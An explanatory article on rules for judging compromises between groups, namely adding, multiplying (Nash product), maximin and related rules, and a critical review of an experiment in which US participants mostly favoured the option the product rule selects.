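# Do people judge fair compromises between groups by adding or multiplying gains?

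## What it means to add or multiply gains

Many decisions suit some groups better than others, such as whether a council spends its one grant on a school, a bus line or a clinic. Welfare economists, moral philosophers and bargaining theorists have proposed rules that rank the options by how much each group would benefit. The best-known rule, which Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians made famous, adds the groups' benefits and picks the option with the largest total. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) derived a rule that multiplies the benefits and picks the option with the largest product. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls rank the options by the benefit to whichever group gains least.

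Theorists have defended these rules mostly with axioms and thought experiments. Economists and psychologists have used surveys, choice experiments and laboratory bargaining to study which rule comes closest to ordinary people's idea of a fair compromise. The answer has some practical importance because anyone who builds a system that sets priorities for many people, including an AI system, has to build some rule into it.

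### Five rules and one example

A group's gain is how much better off the group is under an option than at the fallback point, and the fallback point is what each party gets if nobody agrees on anything. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. Suppose three groups of equal size can carry out one of three plans, and that without agreement no plan goes ahead. The gains, in points on some scale of benefit, are these:

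| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 160 | 54,000 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 | 120,000 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 91,125 | 45 |

The sum rule, also called utilitarian, picks A. The product rule, also called the Nash product, Nash welfare or the Nash bargaining solution, picks B. The minimum rule, also called maximin or Rawlsian, picks C, and its refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next smallest gain, then the next. Where groups differ in size, the sum rule counts each gain once per member, and the product rule raises each gain to the power of the group's size. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tests these weighted rules against each other in an experiment. A problem like this one, in which two rules pick different options, is called a conflict case. If one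 plan were best for every group, all the rules would pick it, so a person's choice wouldn't show which rule they follow.

Another rule, the inequality-penalised sum, takes the total and subtracts a penalty for the differences between groups. Moore and colleagues use a version that extends a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and bases the penalty on the average gap between pairs of groups. In plan A the three gaps are 30, 50 and 80 points, so the average is a little over 53. The average is a little over 13 in plan B and zero in plan C. Which plan comes first depends on how much the rule subtracts for each point of average gap. If it subtracts less than 0.25 points, plan A still comes first. Between 0.25 and 1.125 points, plan B does, and above that, plan C does.

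The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, stated it for two people. In the example, the most the three groups could gain is 90, 60 and 45 respectively. Plan A gives them 100, 100 and 22 per cent of those amounts, plan B 67, 83 and 89 per cent, and plan C 50, 75 and 100 per cent. No plan equalises the fractions, because there are only three plans and they cannot be mixed. A natural substitute is to choose the plan whose smallest fraction is largest, which is plan B.

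When the parties can mix options, the results of the rules can differ by smaller amounts. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin (2002) describes two managers, Ann and Bob, who share a shop that they can run in three ways. Their gains, in thousands of dollars above the lowest sales each could end up with, are 30 for Ann and 0 for Bob under the first arrangement, 20 and 30 under the second, and 0 and 70 under the third. They may split the year among the three. The product rule has them use the second arrangement for seven eighths of the year and the third for the rest, for gains of 17.5 and 35. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Bob slightly more, with gains of about 16 and 38, or 54 per cent of each manager's maximum. Adding the gains would lead them to use the third arrangement all year, leaving Ann with nothing, while the minimum rule would give them 22.5 each.

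### Units and zero points

All of this arithmetic takes the numbers for granted. Suppose group 3 had reported its gains on a scale that runs to 1,000 while the other groups used one that runs to 100, so that its figures become 100, 400 and 450. Or suppose an analyst recorded how well off each group ends up, when every group starts at 200, so that 200 goes onto every figure in the table. The picks change as follows, with the penalised sum set to subtract half a point per point of average gap:

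| Rule | Original figures | Group 3's figures times 10 | 200 added to every figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Product | B | B | A |
| Minimum | C | A | C |
| Inequality-penalised sum | B | C | B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | B | B | B |

Multiplying group 3's figures by ten multiplies every plan's product by ten, so the order of the products doesn't change. But the totals become 250, 510 and 540, which moves plan C from the sum rule's last choice to its first. Adding gains across groups therefore assumes that a point for one group is worth the same as a point for another, which economists call an interpersonal comparison. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes two kinds. The sum rule requires comparisons of differences, such as which of two friends would get more out of a spare concert ticket. The minimum rule requires comparisons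 of levels, to identify who is worst off. Many economists have thought both kinds meaningless because no one has direct access to another person's mind. Harsanyi holds that the comparisons are meaningful even though people often get them wrong.

The product rule avoids the problem of units but depends on where zero is set. Adding 200 to every figure adds 600 to each plan's total, so the sum rule still picks the same plan. The product rule switches from B to A, as it does whenever the added amount exceeds 110, because it responds to proportional change. Moving group 3 from 10 to 40 quadruples its figure, whereas moving it from 210 to 240 raises the figure by only a seventh, too little to make up for what the other two groups give up. So it matters a good deal whether the numbers being multiplied are gains from a fallback or people's overall positions. Moulin shows the same thing for a facility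 that a town must place along a road. Two reasonable ways of setting each resident's zero lead the product rule to different sites, while the sum rule picks the median resident's location under both.

An experimenter has to choose which outcome counts as zero gain. Moore and colleagues kept every outcome at one or more and describe the fallback as one, but their formula multiplies the outcomes rather than each outcome's excess over one. The two calculations can give very different results, because a group that gets exactly one would have a gain of zero, which would make the product of the gains zero however much the other groups got.

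The sum rule can also be made independent of units. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) axiomatises a method that scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, places the others in between, and adds the scores. In the example, A scores 2, B about 1.5 and C exactly 1, and neither rescaling group 3 nor adding 200 would change these scores. The method still compares people, because it assumes that getting one's best option instead of one's worst is worth the same to everyone. The scores also depend on which options define best and worst.

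### The scale that links the sum, the product and the minimum

Multiplying gains ranks plans in the same order as adding the logarithms of those gains. The base-10 logarithms of plan A's gains are 1.95, 1.78 and 1, which add up to 4.73. Plan B's add up to 5.08 and plan C's to 4.96, so B ranks first, then C, then A, as it does when the gains are multiplied. Each doubling counts the same, so taking one group from 10 to 20 is worth as much as taking another from 45 to 90.

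*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) notes that, when goods are divisible, an allocation has the largest product exactly when no switch away from it gives the winners percentage gains that add up to more than the losers' percentage losses. B happens to meet this condition in the example. Switching from B to A raises group 1 by 50 per cent and group 2 by 20 per cent, a total of 70, but cuts group 3 by 75 per cent. Switching from B to C cuts groups 1 and 2 by a combined 35 per cent and raises group 3 by only 12.5 per cent.

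Once the product is a sum of logarithms, it is one member of a family of rules that add up gains after shrinking the large ones. With $u_i$ for the gain of group $i$, the family is

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \log u_i .$$

The number α is the inequality-aversion parameter. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum, and at α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. The value of an extra point to a group that has $u$ points is proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$. If one group has 10 points and another has 90, an extra point counts equally for both at α = 0, nine times as much for the poorer group at α = 1, and 81 times as much at α = 2.

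Moulin considers continuous rankings of positive gains that treat everyone alike and count more as better, and derives the family from three further requirements. First, people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Second, changing the unit for everyone's gains together should not change the ranking. Third, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that keeps the total constant and narrows the gap should never make things worse. These conditions rule out formulas that reward concentration, such as a sum of squares, and leave open only the degree of aversion to inequality.

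In the example, plan A is best for α below about 0.26, plan C is best above about 8.6, and plan B is best in between. A rule that adds square roots (α = 0.5) picks B, and so does a rule with α = 5, which goes a long way towards counting only the worst-off group's gain. Outside this family, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks B, as does the inequality-penalised sum for a wide range of penalties. Choosing plan B is therefore evidence against the plain sum and the strict minimum, but hardly any evidence of multiplying. To establish that α is near 1, an experimenter would need cases where the product and rules with nearby values of α pick different plans. These are harder to construct because rules with similar values of α so often agree.

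### How Nash and his successors arrived at the product

Nash did not set out to balance equality against efficiency. He considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and he asked how much each should expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He took their utilities from the theory of choice under risk, which fixes a person's numbers only up to the choice of a zero and a unit; he put the zero at no cooperation and left the units arbitrary, so that a change of units could not matter. To this he added three conditions:

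- The two never settle on a bargain when another would be better for both.
- If the set of possible bargains looks the same from either side, they get equal amounts.
- If they would settle on a certain bargain from a large set, they would still settle on it after some of the other bargains had dropped out.

Only the product rule meets all of these conditions. To prove this, we can choose units so that the bargain with the largest product gives each person exactly 1. No available bargain can then have a total above 2, because some mix of it with the (1, 1) bargain would have a product above 1, the maximum. The available set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose best equal point is (1, 1). The first two conditions require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set, and the third requires the same choice from the original set.

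In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the sum rule would leave it with Bill, raising the total gain from 17 to 18. Under the sum rule, it would be equally good for Bill to give up only the book and take everything Jack owns, because that trade also totals 18, even though Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. The product rule applies only to bargains that leave nobody below the fallback point. Nash also regarded the points as arbitrary, so he would have seen no meaning in a total of Bill's and Jack's points.

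In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the product of gains from two bargainers to a whole society. They ranked policies by the product of people's gains, measured from an "origin" instead of the no-deal outcome. The origin is one of the worst possible states for everyone. They derived this ranking from conditions on a social ordering, including respect for unanimous preferences and equal treatment of individuals. Gains measured from a catastrophe are much larger than gains measured from the status quo, and as the example showed, moving the zero point can change the answer.

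Moulin gives an example of how the number of people in each group affects the welfare version. Workers share one radio, and each likes exactly one of five stations. The sum rule plays the most popular station all day, and the minimum rule gives each station a fifth of the time, however few its fans. The product rule gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans. Under the product rule, fans gain nothing by claiming to love their station more intensely. They would benefit from exaggerating their enjoyment under the sum rule and from understating it under the minimum rule.

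The contestable condition is the one about bargains dropping out. As Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, both solutions satisfy a weak form of the no-waste condition, symmetry and indifference to units. Only the product rule satisfies these together with Nash's independence condition. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies them together with a monotonicity condition, roughly that a party should not lose when the possibilities expand in its favour. The two rules respond differently if the example gains a plan D that gives 100 points to group 3 and nothing to the others. The sum, product and minimum rules all pick the same plans as before. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, in its stand-in form, switches from plan B to plan C, because the 40 points group 3 gets under B are now only 40% of the most it could gain. People can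 reasonably disagree about whether a plan that nobody would adopt should affect what counts as fair.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Harsanyi's case for adding also begins with risk. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that individuals and society both evaluate uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example to explain why addition follows. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, the toss decides which one of them gets their fruit. Each person has an even chance of getting their fruit in either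 lottery, so each is indifferent between the two, and by assumption society is too. The value of satisfying both plus the value of satisfying neither must therefore equal the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone. If satisfying neither has a value of zero, the value of satisfying both is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone.

The product rule violates this equality because it scores any outcome zero if either person gains nothing. Peitler and Schlag make the general point that no social preference obeying the axioms of expected utility ranks either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution first in every bargaining problem. A defender of the product rule can reject the premise about the two lotteries. Someone who cares about equal outcomes may well prefer that Ann and Bob win or lose together, even though neither of them minds which lottery they face.

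In a second argument, Harsanyi imagined a sympathetic observer who chooses without knowing whose place in society he or she will take, with an equal chance of taking anyone's. If the observer maximises expected utility, he or she will choose the option with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also has the highest total.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers Harsanyi adds describe choices under risk and need not be amounts of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. If utility rises with the square root of well-being, total utility is higher when two people have five units of well-being each than when one has ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same. Adding these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, partly defend Harsanyi. They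 assume a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities, and prove that any observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must then rank social states by a weighted version of that sum.

Sen's objection makes experiments harder to interpret, because they describe options in dollars, days or years, and people may not value these in proportion to the amount. For example, a participant who thinks satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the dollars received, and who adds up satisfaction, will choose the option with the largest product of dollars.

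### Fair to whom, and decided by whom

The theorists behind these rules were working on different problems, and the evidence is just as mixed. Moulin writes of an arbitrator or benevolent dictator who compares options for other people and has nothing to gain. In the matching experiment, participants see a conflict in which they have no stake and judge which option is the fairest or the best compromise.

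Harsanyi's observer does have a stake in the outcome. Researchers imitate that position by having participants choose a rule before they learn their own place. In related studies, people divide money between themselves and others. These choices reflect self-interest or caution as well as views about fairness. A person with an equal chance of belonging to each group in the example can expect about 53 points from plan A and 50 from plan B, but plan A carries a one-in-three chance of only 10. Many people would choose B just to avoid that risk, even if they had no opinion about what is fair between the groups.

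Bargaining power can change which plan the product rule picks. Suppose group 1 finds a better alternative, worth 50 points to it, in case the talks fail. Its gains from the three plans fall to 40, 10 and minus 5, so it will refuse plan C. The product of gains is now 24,000 for plan A and 20,000 for plan B, so the product rule switches to A, group 1's favorite, even though nobody's final position under any of the plans has changed. This is a sensible forecast of a negotiation, since a party that can walk away tends to get more. But an onlooker might see no reason why group 3 should drop from 40 points to 10 because group 1 has a better alternative. Nash's paper blurs the distinction between predicting a settlement and judging it fair, since it presents the solution both as what rational bargainers would expect and as a "fair bargain". When the economist Ken Binmore and his colleagues had people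 bargain over outcomes on which the rules disagree, the settlements were evidence of what the participants would accept, but not necessarily of what they thought was fair.

Even an onlooker with no stake may answer differently depending on what the points measure. Moulin illustrates this by varying his radio example. When the stations play music and the listeners just have different tastes, he finds proportional shares appealing. When each station carries news from a different home town and the listeners are far from home, he thinks equal time for every town makes more sense, however few listeners come from it. If the five stations are replaced by five sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nearly everyone would choose the boat with the most people on board, as the sum rule recommends.

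## The experiment that set the product against the sum

Theorists had argued over these rules for decades, but Moore and colleagues describe their study as the first to test the sum against the product by asking ordinary people to choose. They wrote short problems about a health department, each with three groups and three proposals, and asked participants which proposal was the best compromise. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants chose the product's by a wide margin, and they chose the sum's less often than they would have by picking at random.

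### The task

In each problem, a local health department wants advice on a project. It has estimated how much each of three proposals would benefit three groups of equal size, and participants learn only those estimates about the proposals. The benefit takes one of four forms: fewer days' wait for an appointment, fewer minutes of travel, a cheaper visit or more years of life. Because the groups are equal in size, participants have less to keep in mind, and the product rule doesn't need exponents to weight the groups by size.

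Moore and colleagues made two sets of problems. In the Focused set, every figure is 1, 51 or 101. A conflict case with those values can look like this, where 101 might mean that the average member of a group waits 101 days less:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Two | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| Three | 1 | 51 | 1 | 53 | 51 |

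Proposal one has the largest sum of gains, and proposal two has the largest product. Proposal three has neither, so a participant who chooses it is following some other principle or has misread the problem.

In the Random set, the figures can be any whole number from 1 to 101. Each set makes up for a weakness in the other. Three evenly spaced values are easy to understand, but they may not represent compromise problems in general. Random figures cover a much wider range of problems, though these may have so little in common that the answers are hard to compare.

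Conflict cases make up under 1 per cent of the possible Focused combinations and about 17 per cent of a large sample of Random problems, so the experimenters drew conflict and agreement cases separately. Each set has 18 conflict cases and 16 agreement cases, in which both rules pick the same option. They argue that this sampling cannot help either rule, since it selects only for disagreement. That seems right for the sum and the product, but in the Focused conflict cases the product's option is always the more even of the two, so several other rules would tend to pick it too.

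The wording may also have mattered. In a replica of the survey written for language models, Moore and colleagues let the reader decide what makes one compromise better than another, and advise anyone who gets stuck to follow their gut. But they also write that several parties may have to accept slightly worse outcomes to "best balance the desires of the group". If the human participants read the same line, it could have nudged them towards even options. The word "compromise" could have done so by itself. Few people would call it a compromise to give two groups 101 days and the third group one day, even if it might be good policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people regard as a compromise than about which proposal they would want the department to adopt.

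### Charts and participants

Nine numbers are hard to compare at a glance, so three of the four versions of the survey included charts. One version had an area chart, one had a volume chart, one had both in random order, and one had only the numbers. The area chart has a bar for each group under each proposal. The bar's width shows the size of the group and its height shows the gain, so the proposal with the largest total covers the largest area. The volume chart shows each proposal as a box whose length, width and height are the gains of the three groups, so the proposal with the largest product has the box with the largest volume. In the example, proposal one is a thin sheet and proposal two is a cube.

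The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All lived in the United States, had submitted at least 10,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 97 per cent. To qualify, candidates also had to correctly answer all 13 multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, and only 646 of 3,239 did. About 15 per cent of those who took the main survey failed an attention check, and the experimenters replaced them.

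These people were more practised at online tasks, and probably better with charts, than most Americans. The qualification test also taught them something close to the product rule by explaining that a box with sides of 1, 1 and 100 is longer than a box with even sides but has less space inside. Some participants had therefore just learned to compare boxes by volume when they judged the proposals. But the test also covered areas and didn't mention compromise, so any effect on the answers may have been small.

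Each version of the survey had 102 participants. Everyone judged four problems, one for each kind of benefit, and three people answered each combination of problem and benefit. This gave 216 answers to conflict cases and 192 answers to the 16 agreement cases in each version. In five of the agreement cases, however, two options tied under one of the rules. For example, gains of 101, 1 and 1 have the same total as gains of 1, 51 and 51, although the second product is about 26 times as large. Excluding those five cases leaves 11 agreement cases and 132 answers.

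### What people chose

The answers for the Focused set came out as follows:

| Display | Product's option, of 216 | Sum's option, of 216 | Third option, of 216 | Agreement cases: option both rules favour, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |
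| No chart | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 (42%) |

Moore and colleagues compare each count with the third of answers that random guessing would produce. In all four versions, participants chose the product's option significantly more often than that and the sum's option significantly less often. The test treats the 216 answers as independent, although the 102 participants gave about two each. This overstates the precision, but not by enough to change the main result. Even if each participant counted as a single answer, the smallest gap between the product and the sum, in the no-chart version, would be nearly five standard errors.

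The charts don't seem to have steered people towards the rules they illustrate. If they had, the area chart would have raised support for the sum, since its largest shape marks the sum's option. Instead, the product's option got its highest share with the area chart and, of the three chart versions, its lowest with the volume chart, which Moore and colleagues find striking. However, both charts make it obvious when a group gets almost nothing. A gain of 1 appears as a bar too short to see in the area chart and as a flattened box in the volume chart. So the charts could have increased support for the product's option by drawing attention to the losing group, whichever rule they illustrate.

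Anyone who applied either rule correctly would get every agreement case right, so these cases serve as a benchmark. With charts, participants chose the option both rules favoured 64 to 76 per cent of the time. They chose the product's option about as often in conflict cases (67 to 76 per cent). The product's option therefore seems to have lost little or no support when its rival had a larger total.

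The counts pool all four kinds of benefit, as does Moore and colleagues' analysis. People may want to share some goods more evenly than others, as Moulin's radio and rescue examples suggest. For instance, someone might accept a large total at one group's expense when the benefit is a cheaper visit but not when it is years of life. Each kind of benefit accounts for 54 of the 216 conflict answers in each version, which would be enough to reveal a large difference if analysed separately.

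### How noisy the answers were without charts

In the version with numbers alone, no picture could have influenced the answers, but the results were by far the noisiest. Participants chose the option that neither rule favours 63 times out of 216, more often than they chose the option favoured by the sum. In the agreement cases, only 42 per cent chose the option that both rules favour, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

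Guessing explains only part of this, because people who guess should choose the sum's option as often as the third one. Some participants may have looked for the smallest numbers, since it is easy to mistake a cut of 101 days for a wait of 101 days. The survey had an attention check for each problem, but attentive people could still make that mistake. Another oddity is that participants without charts chose the product's option in 54 per cent of conflict cases, yet found the right answer in only 42 per cent of agreement cases. That gap could be due to chance, or people may have been looking for something simpler than a large product, such as three similar numbers, which is easier to spot in some problems than in others.

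Moore and colleagues present the charts as necessary for clear data and say that participants favoured the product only weakly without them, which in one way undersells the result. Without charts, 76 per cent of the people who chose either the product's option or the sum's chose the product's, compared with 79 to 87 per cent with charts. So the product lost support mostly to the third option, and the sum gained very little. The noise makes it harder to estimate how many people really prefer the product's option, but it is no reason to think that many prefer the sum's.

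### The Random set and the other two rules

Moore and colleagues preregistered a further study with the Random set, recording their plan before they ran it. To keep it simple, they used only the version without charts. Participants again favoured the product over the sum. This matters because the Focused set has so few kinds of conflict, and a preference that appeared only with the figures 1, 51 and 101 would be weak evidence about compromises in general. The preregistration is also welcome because the researchers began the project partly to question assumptions behind adding. One of their complaints was that a small group with very strong preferences can swing a total.

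They also compared the product with leximin, a version of the minimum rule, and again found a strong preference for the product. Leximin and the product rank every combination of 1, 51 and 101 in the same order, so choices in the Focused set can't show which of the two rules a person followed. Only the Random set can support this comparison.

To test the inequality-penalised sum, Moore and colleagues rescored the answers people had given with the area chart. Their version of the rule has a weight that runs from 0, where it is the plain sum, to 1, where only equality counts. They tried eleven weights in steps of 0.1 and looked at the cases in which the penalised sum and the product led to different choices. At every weight that produced such cases, participants preferred the product's option.

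At a weight of 0, there were 216 answers to cases where the two rules disagreed. There were 96 at 0.1 and none at 0.2 or 0.3, where the rules picked the same option every time. At 0.4 there were 24, from just two problems, and at higher weights there were between 72 and 96. Below 0.2, the penalised sum accepts more inequality than the product does, and above 0.3, it gives up more total gain to reduce inequality. Participants disliked both departures from the product. This is good evidence against extreme versions of the penalised sum, but not against the moderate versions, which its supporters would be most likely to defend. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing new cases, for example with groups of different sizes.

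### Does choosing the product's option mean thinking about agreement?

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have contractualist intuitions about compromise. Contractualists hold, roughly, that the right arrangement is one that everyone affected would agree to. Maximizing the product of gains represents this idea formally because Nash derived it as the solution to a bargaining problem. The conclusion fits a theory that Levine and others have developed, in which people make many moral judgments by imagining, roughly and with little effort, what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate.

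The step from the product to agreement is less secure than the result itself. Moore and colleagues considered other ways to formalise agreement, and some give quite different answers. In one, the groups vote in turn, each anticipating the others' votes. If two equally powerful groups have opposite favourites and share a second choice in between, the outcome depends on who votes first, and the middle option never wins. In another example, a large group wants something that two smaller groups dislike. The smaller groups could unite behind their shared second choice, but each does better by voting for its own favourite and leaving the other to support the compromise. Other approaches had several possible outcomes or left it unclear how much credit each member of a coalition should get. The researchers chose the product because it always gives an answer and is the standard model of bargaining.

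These are sensible reasons for choosing a model, but they don't show that participants were thinking about agreement. Someone might choose 51 for each group over 101, 101 and 1 because the third group would never accept the alternative. Someone else might make the same choice because they feel sorry for the third group, or think the first two don't need that much. The survey recorded only people's answers, so it doesn't show which of these reasons they had.

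Moore and colleagues also don't think that people multiply three numbers in their heads. They leave open how people reach answers that match the product. They allow that another formal version of contractualism might fit better, or that people may use different methods in different circumstances.

The researchers mention some limits on how far the result extends. All the participants were adults in the United States. Every problem gave exact outcomes and group sizes and a short list of options, while most real decisions involve much vaguer information. People might also respond differently if they knew how each group ranked the options but not how much it preferred one to another. The researchers also gave the same problems to language models, the best of which leaned towards the product too, and counted how often the two rules conflict in existing datasets. But neither exercise shows whether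 people elsewhere, or people facing less clearly defined choices, would answer as these participants did.

### Later versions and a related experiment

The researchers presented the work at two conferences in 2024. *Perceptions of Compromise*, the version for the Cognitive Science Society, has the same main finding, as does the version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Both report the same project, so they add no independent support. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Levine's *Publications* page and Moore's homepage both list it as under review, though their newest entries date from 2024 and 2025 respectively. No one seems to have published a direct replication.

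The closest later experiment bears on the contractualist reading. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked onlookers for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one of which had an advantage. In one study, the parties faced a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another, they could trade with a third party. In both, onlookers overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard models of bargaining predicted their answers precisely. In a donation setting, people instead wanted to split the amount equally or give more to the disadvantaged party.

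So people judge as bargaining theory predicts in some situations but not others. A health department deciding whom to help looks more like a donor than a negotiator. None of its three groups has a stronger bargaining position than the others, so concern for equality and bargaining theory both favor the even option. An experimenter could distinguish the two by improving one group's fallback without changing anyone's final outcome. That can change which option the product rule selects, but a person who cares only about how evenly things turn out would still choose the same one.

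## Which other rules would produce the same answers

Participants clearly preferred the option the product rule selects to the one the sum rule selects, but they could have made the same choices without following the product rule. The options offered determine whether the experiment can distinguish the product rule from other rules. The Focused set has few enough options to check by hand.

### Ten combinations and one strict disagreement

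If it doesn't matter which group gets which figure, three gains of 1, 51 or 101 can make only ten combinations. Here they are in order of their products, with the average gap between pairs of groups in the last column:

| Gains | Sum | Product | Groups that get only 1 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 101, 1, 1 | 103 | 101 | 2 | 66.7 |
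| 51, 51, 1 | 103 | 2,601 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 101, 51, 1 | 153 | 5,151 | 1 | 66.7 |
| 101, 101, 1 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 | 66.7 |
| 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 0 | 0 |
| 101, 51, 51 | 203 | 262,701 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 101, 101, 51 | 253 | 520,251 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 101, 101, 101 | 303 | 1,030,301 | 0 | 0 |

The sum falls only once going down the table, from (101, 101, 1) to (51, 51, 51). The product of (51, 51, 51) is 13 times as large, but its sum is 50 lower. This is the only pair of combinations that the sum and the product rank in strictly opposite orders.

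Any other conflict must come from a tie in the sum. There are three such ties: (101, 1, 1) with (51, 51, 1), (101, 51, 1) with (51, 51, 51), and (101, 101, 1) with (101, 51, 51). The options in each pair differ only by a transfer of 50 points from a group with 101 to a group with 1. The transfer always raises the product, so the product rule selects the second option. It leaves the sum unchanged, so someone who follows the sum rule could choose either.

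Of Moore and colleagues' 18 conflict cases, 10 must have been ties on the sum, and only 8 set (101, 101, 1) against (51, 51, 51). This follows from their analysis of the inequality-penalised sum, where a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the number of answers to conflict cases from 216 to 96. Each problem had 12 answers, so the number of conflict cases fell from 18 to 8. Even a tiny penalty breaks a tie in favour of the more even option, which also has the higher product, so the tie stops counting as a conflict. But a weight of 0.1 is too small to make (51, 51, 51) beat (101, 101, 1), so those cases still counted.

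In more than half of the conflict cases, the option counted as the product rule's choice also had the largest sum, so choosing it was not evidence against the sum rule. The overall percentages therefore don't show how often people turned down a larger total.

The main finding holds despite this problem. If everyone cared about the total and used equality only to break ties, they would choose the product's option in the 10 ties and the sum's option in the 8 strict conflicts. The sum's option would then get 96 of the 216 answers in each version of the survey. It actually got between 24 and 38. Mistakes could explain part of that shortfall, but hardly all of it. The 96 answers that remain at a weight of 0.1 are the answers to the 8 strict conflicts in the area chart version, and participants strongly preferred the product's option there too.

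### How far the choices narrow down α

Someone who chooses (51, 51, 51) over (101, 101, 1) may not be multiplying. Adding square roots, which corresponds to an inequality-aversion parameter (α) of 0.5, also favours the even option. It scores 3 × √51, or about 21.4, while the uneven option scores 2 × √101 + 1, or about 21.1. The even option wins once α exceeds about 0.47. In the three tied pairs, any α above zero favours the more even option.

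Every other step down the table raises one figure and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is an improvement under every rule in the family, whatever the value of α. All values of α above 0.47 therefore put the ten combinations in the same order. A person who adds square roots, a person who multiplies and a person who follows leximin would give identical answers to every problem in the Focused set, including the agreement cases. The plain minimum rule produces many ties, because six of the ten combinations have a smallest gain of 1, but it never strictly disagrees with the product.

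The inequality-penalised sum can also rank combinations in the same order as the product. Moore and colleagues' version multiplies the average gain by one minus the penalty weight, then subtracts the weight times the average gap. Replacing (101, 101, 1) with (51, 51, 51) lowers the average gain by 16.7 points and the average gap by 66.7 points, to zero. At a weight of 0.2, the two changes cancel, since 0.8 × 16.7 and 0.2 × 66.7 are both 13.3, and the paper's table counts the tie as agreement. At any weight between 0.2 and one third, the penalised sum ranks all ten combinations as the product does.

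When the weight is above one third, the penalised sum can reject an improvement for one group that takes nothing from the others. At a weight of 0.4, for example, (51, 51, 51) scores 30.6 and (101, 51, 51) scores only 27.3, so the rule would deny one group an extra 50 days. Whenever the penalised sum and the product choose differently at these higher weights, the lowest, middle and highest gains in the penalised sum's choice are no larger than those in the product's choice, and at least one is smaller. Participants mostly rejected such options, so they evidently did not want equality when it benefited nobody.

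### What the Random set adds

The Random set separates these rules better. Exact ties are rare when a figure can be any whole number from 1 to 101, so nearly all of its conflicts between the sum and the product are strict. It also includes problems in which leximin and the product disagree. For instance, leximin ranks gains of 25, 30 and 30 above gains of 20, 90 and 90 because the smallest gain is 5 points higher, but 20, 90 and 90 have a much larger product. Participants favoured the product over leximin, which is evidence that they weren't looking only at the worst-off group.

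This still leaves a wide range for α, since anyone with an α below about 4.3 would choose 20, 90 and 90 in that example. Conflicts between the sum and the product can be just as uninformative at the other end of the scale. Moore and colleagues illustrate the Random set with combinations that include (1, 17, 90) and (5, 53, 48). Their sums are 108 and 106, and their products are 1,530 and 12,720. If a problem offered both, adding and multiplying would give different answers, but anyone with an α above about 0.05 would choose (5, 53, 48), so even someone who is very nearly a utilitarian could choose it.

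How tightly the Random answers limit α therefore depends on how close the options were in the 18 sampled conflict cases and how consistently people answered. The published comparisons count how often people sided with each rule and don't estimate α. Moore and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could fit α to the individual answers, though the estimate might be imprecise because the Random study had no charts.

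### Shortcuts that lead to the same choices

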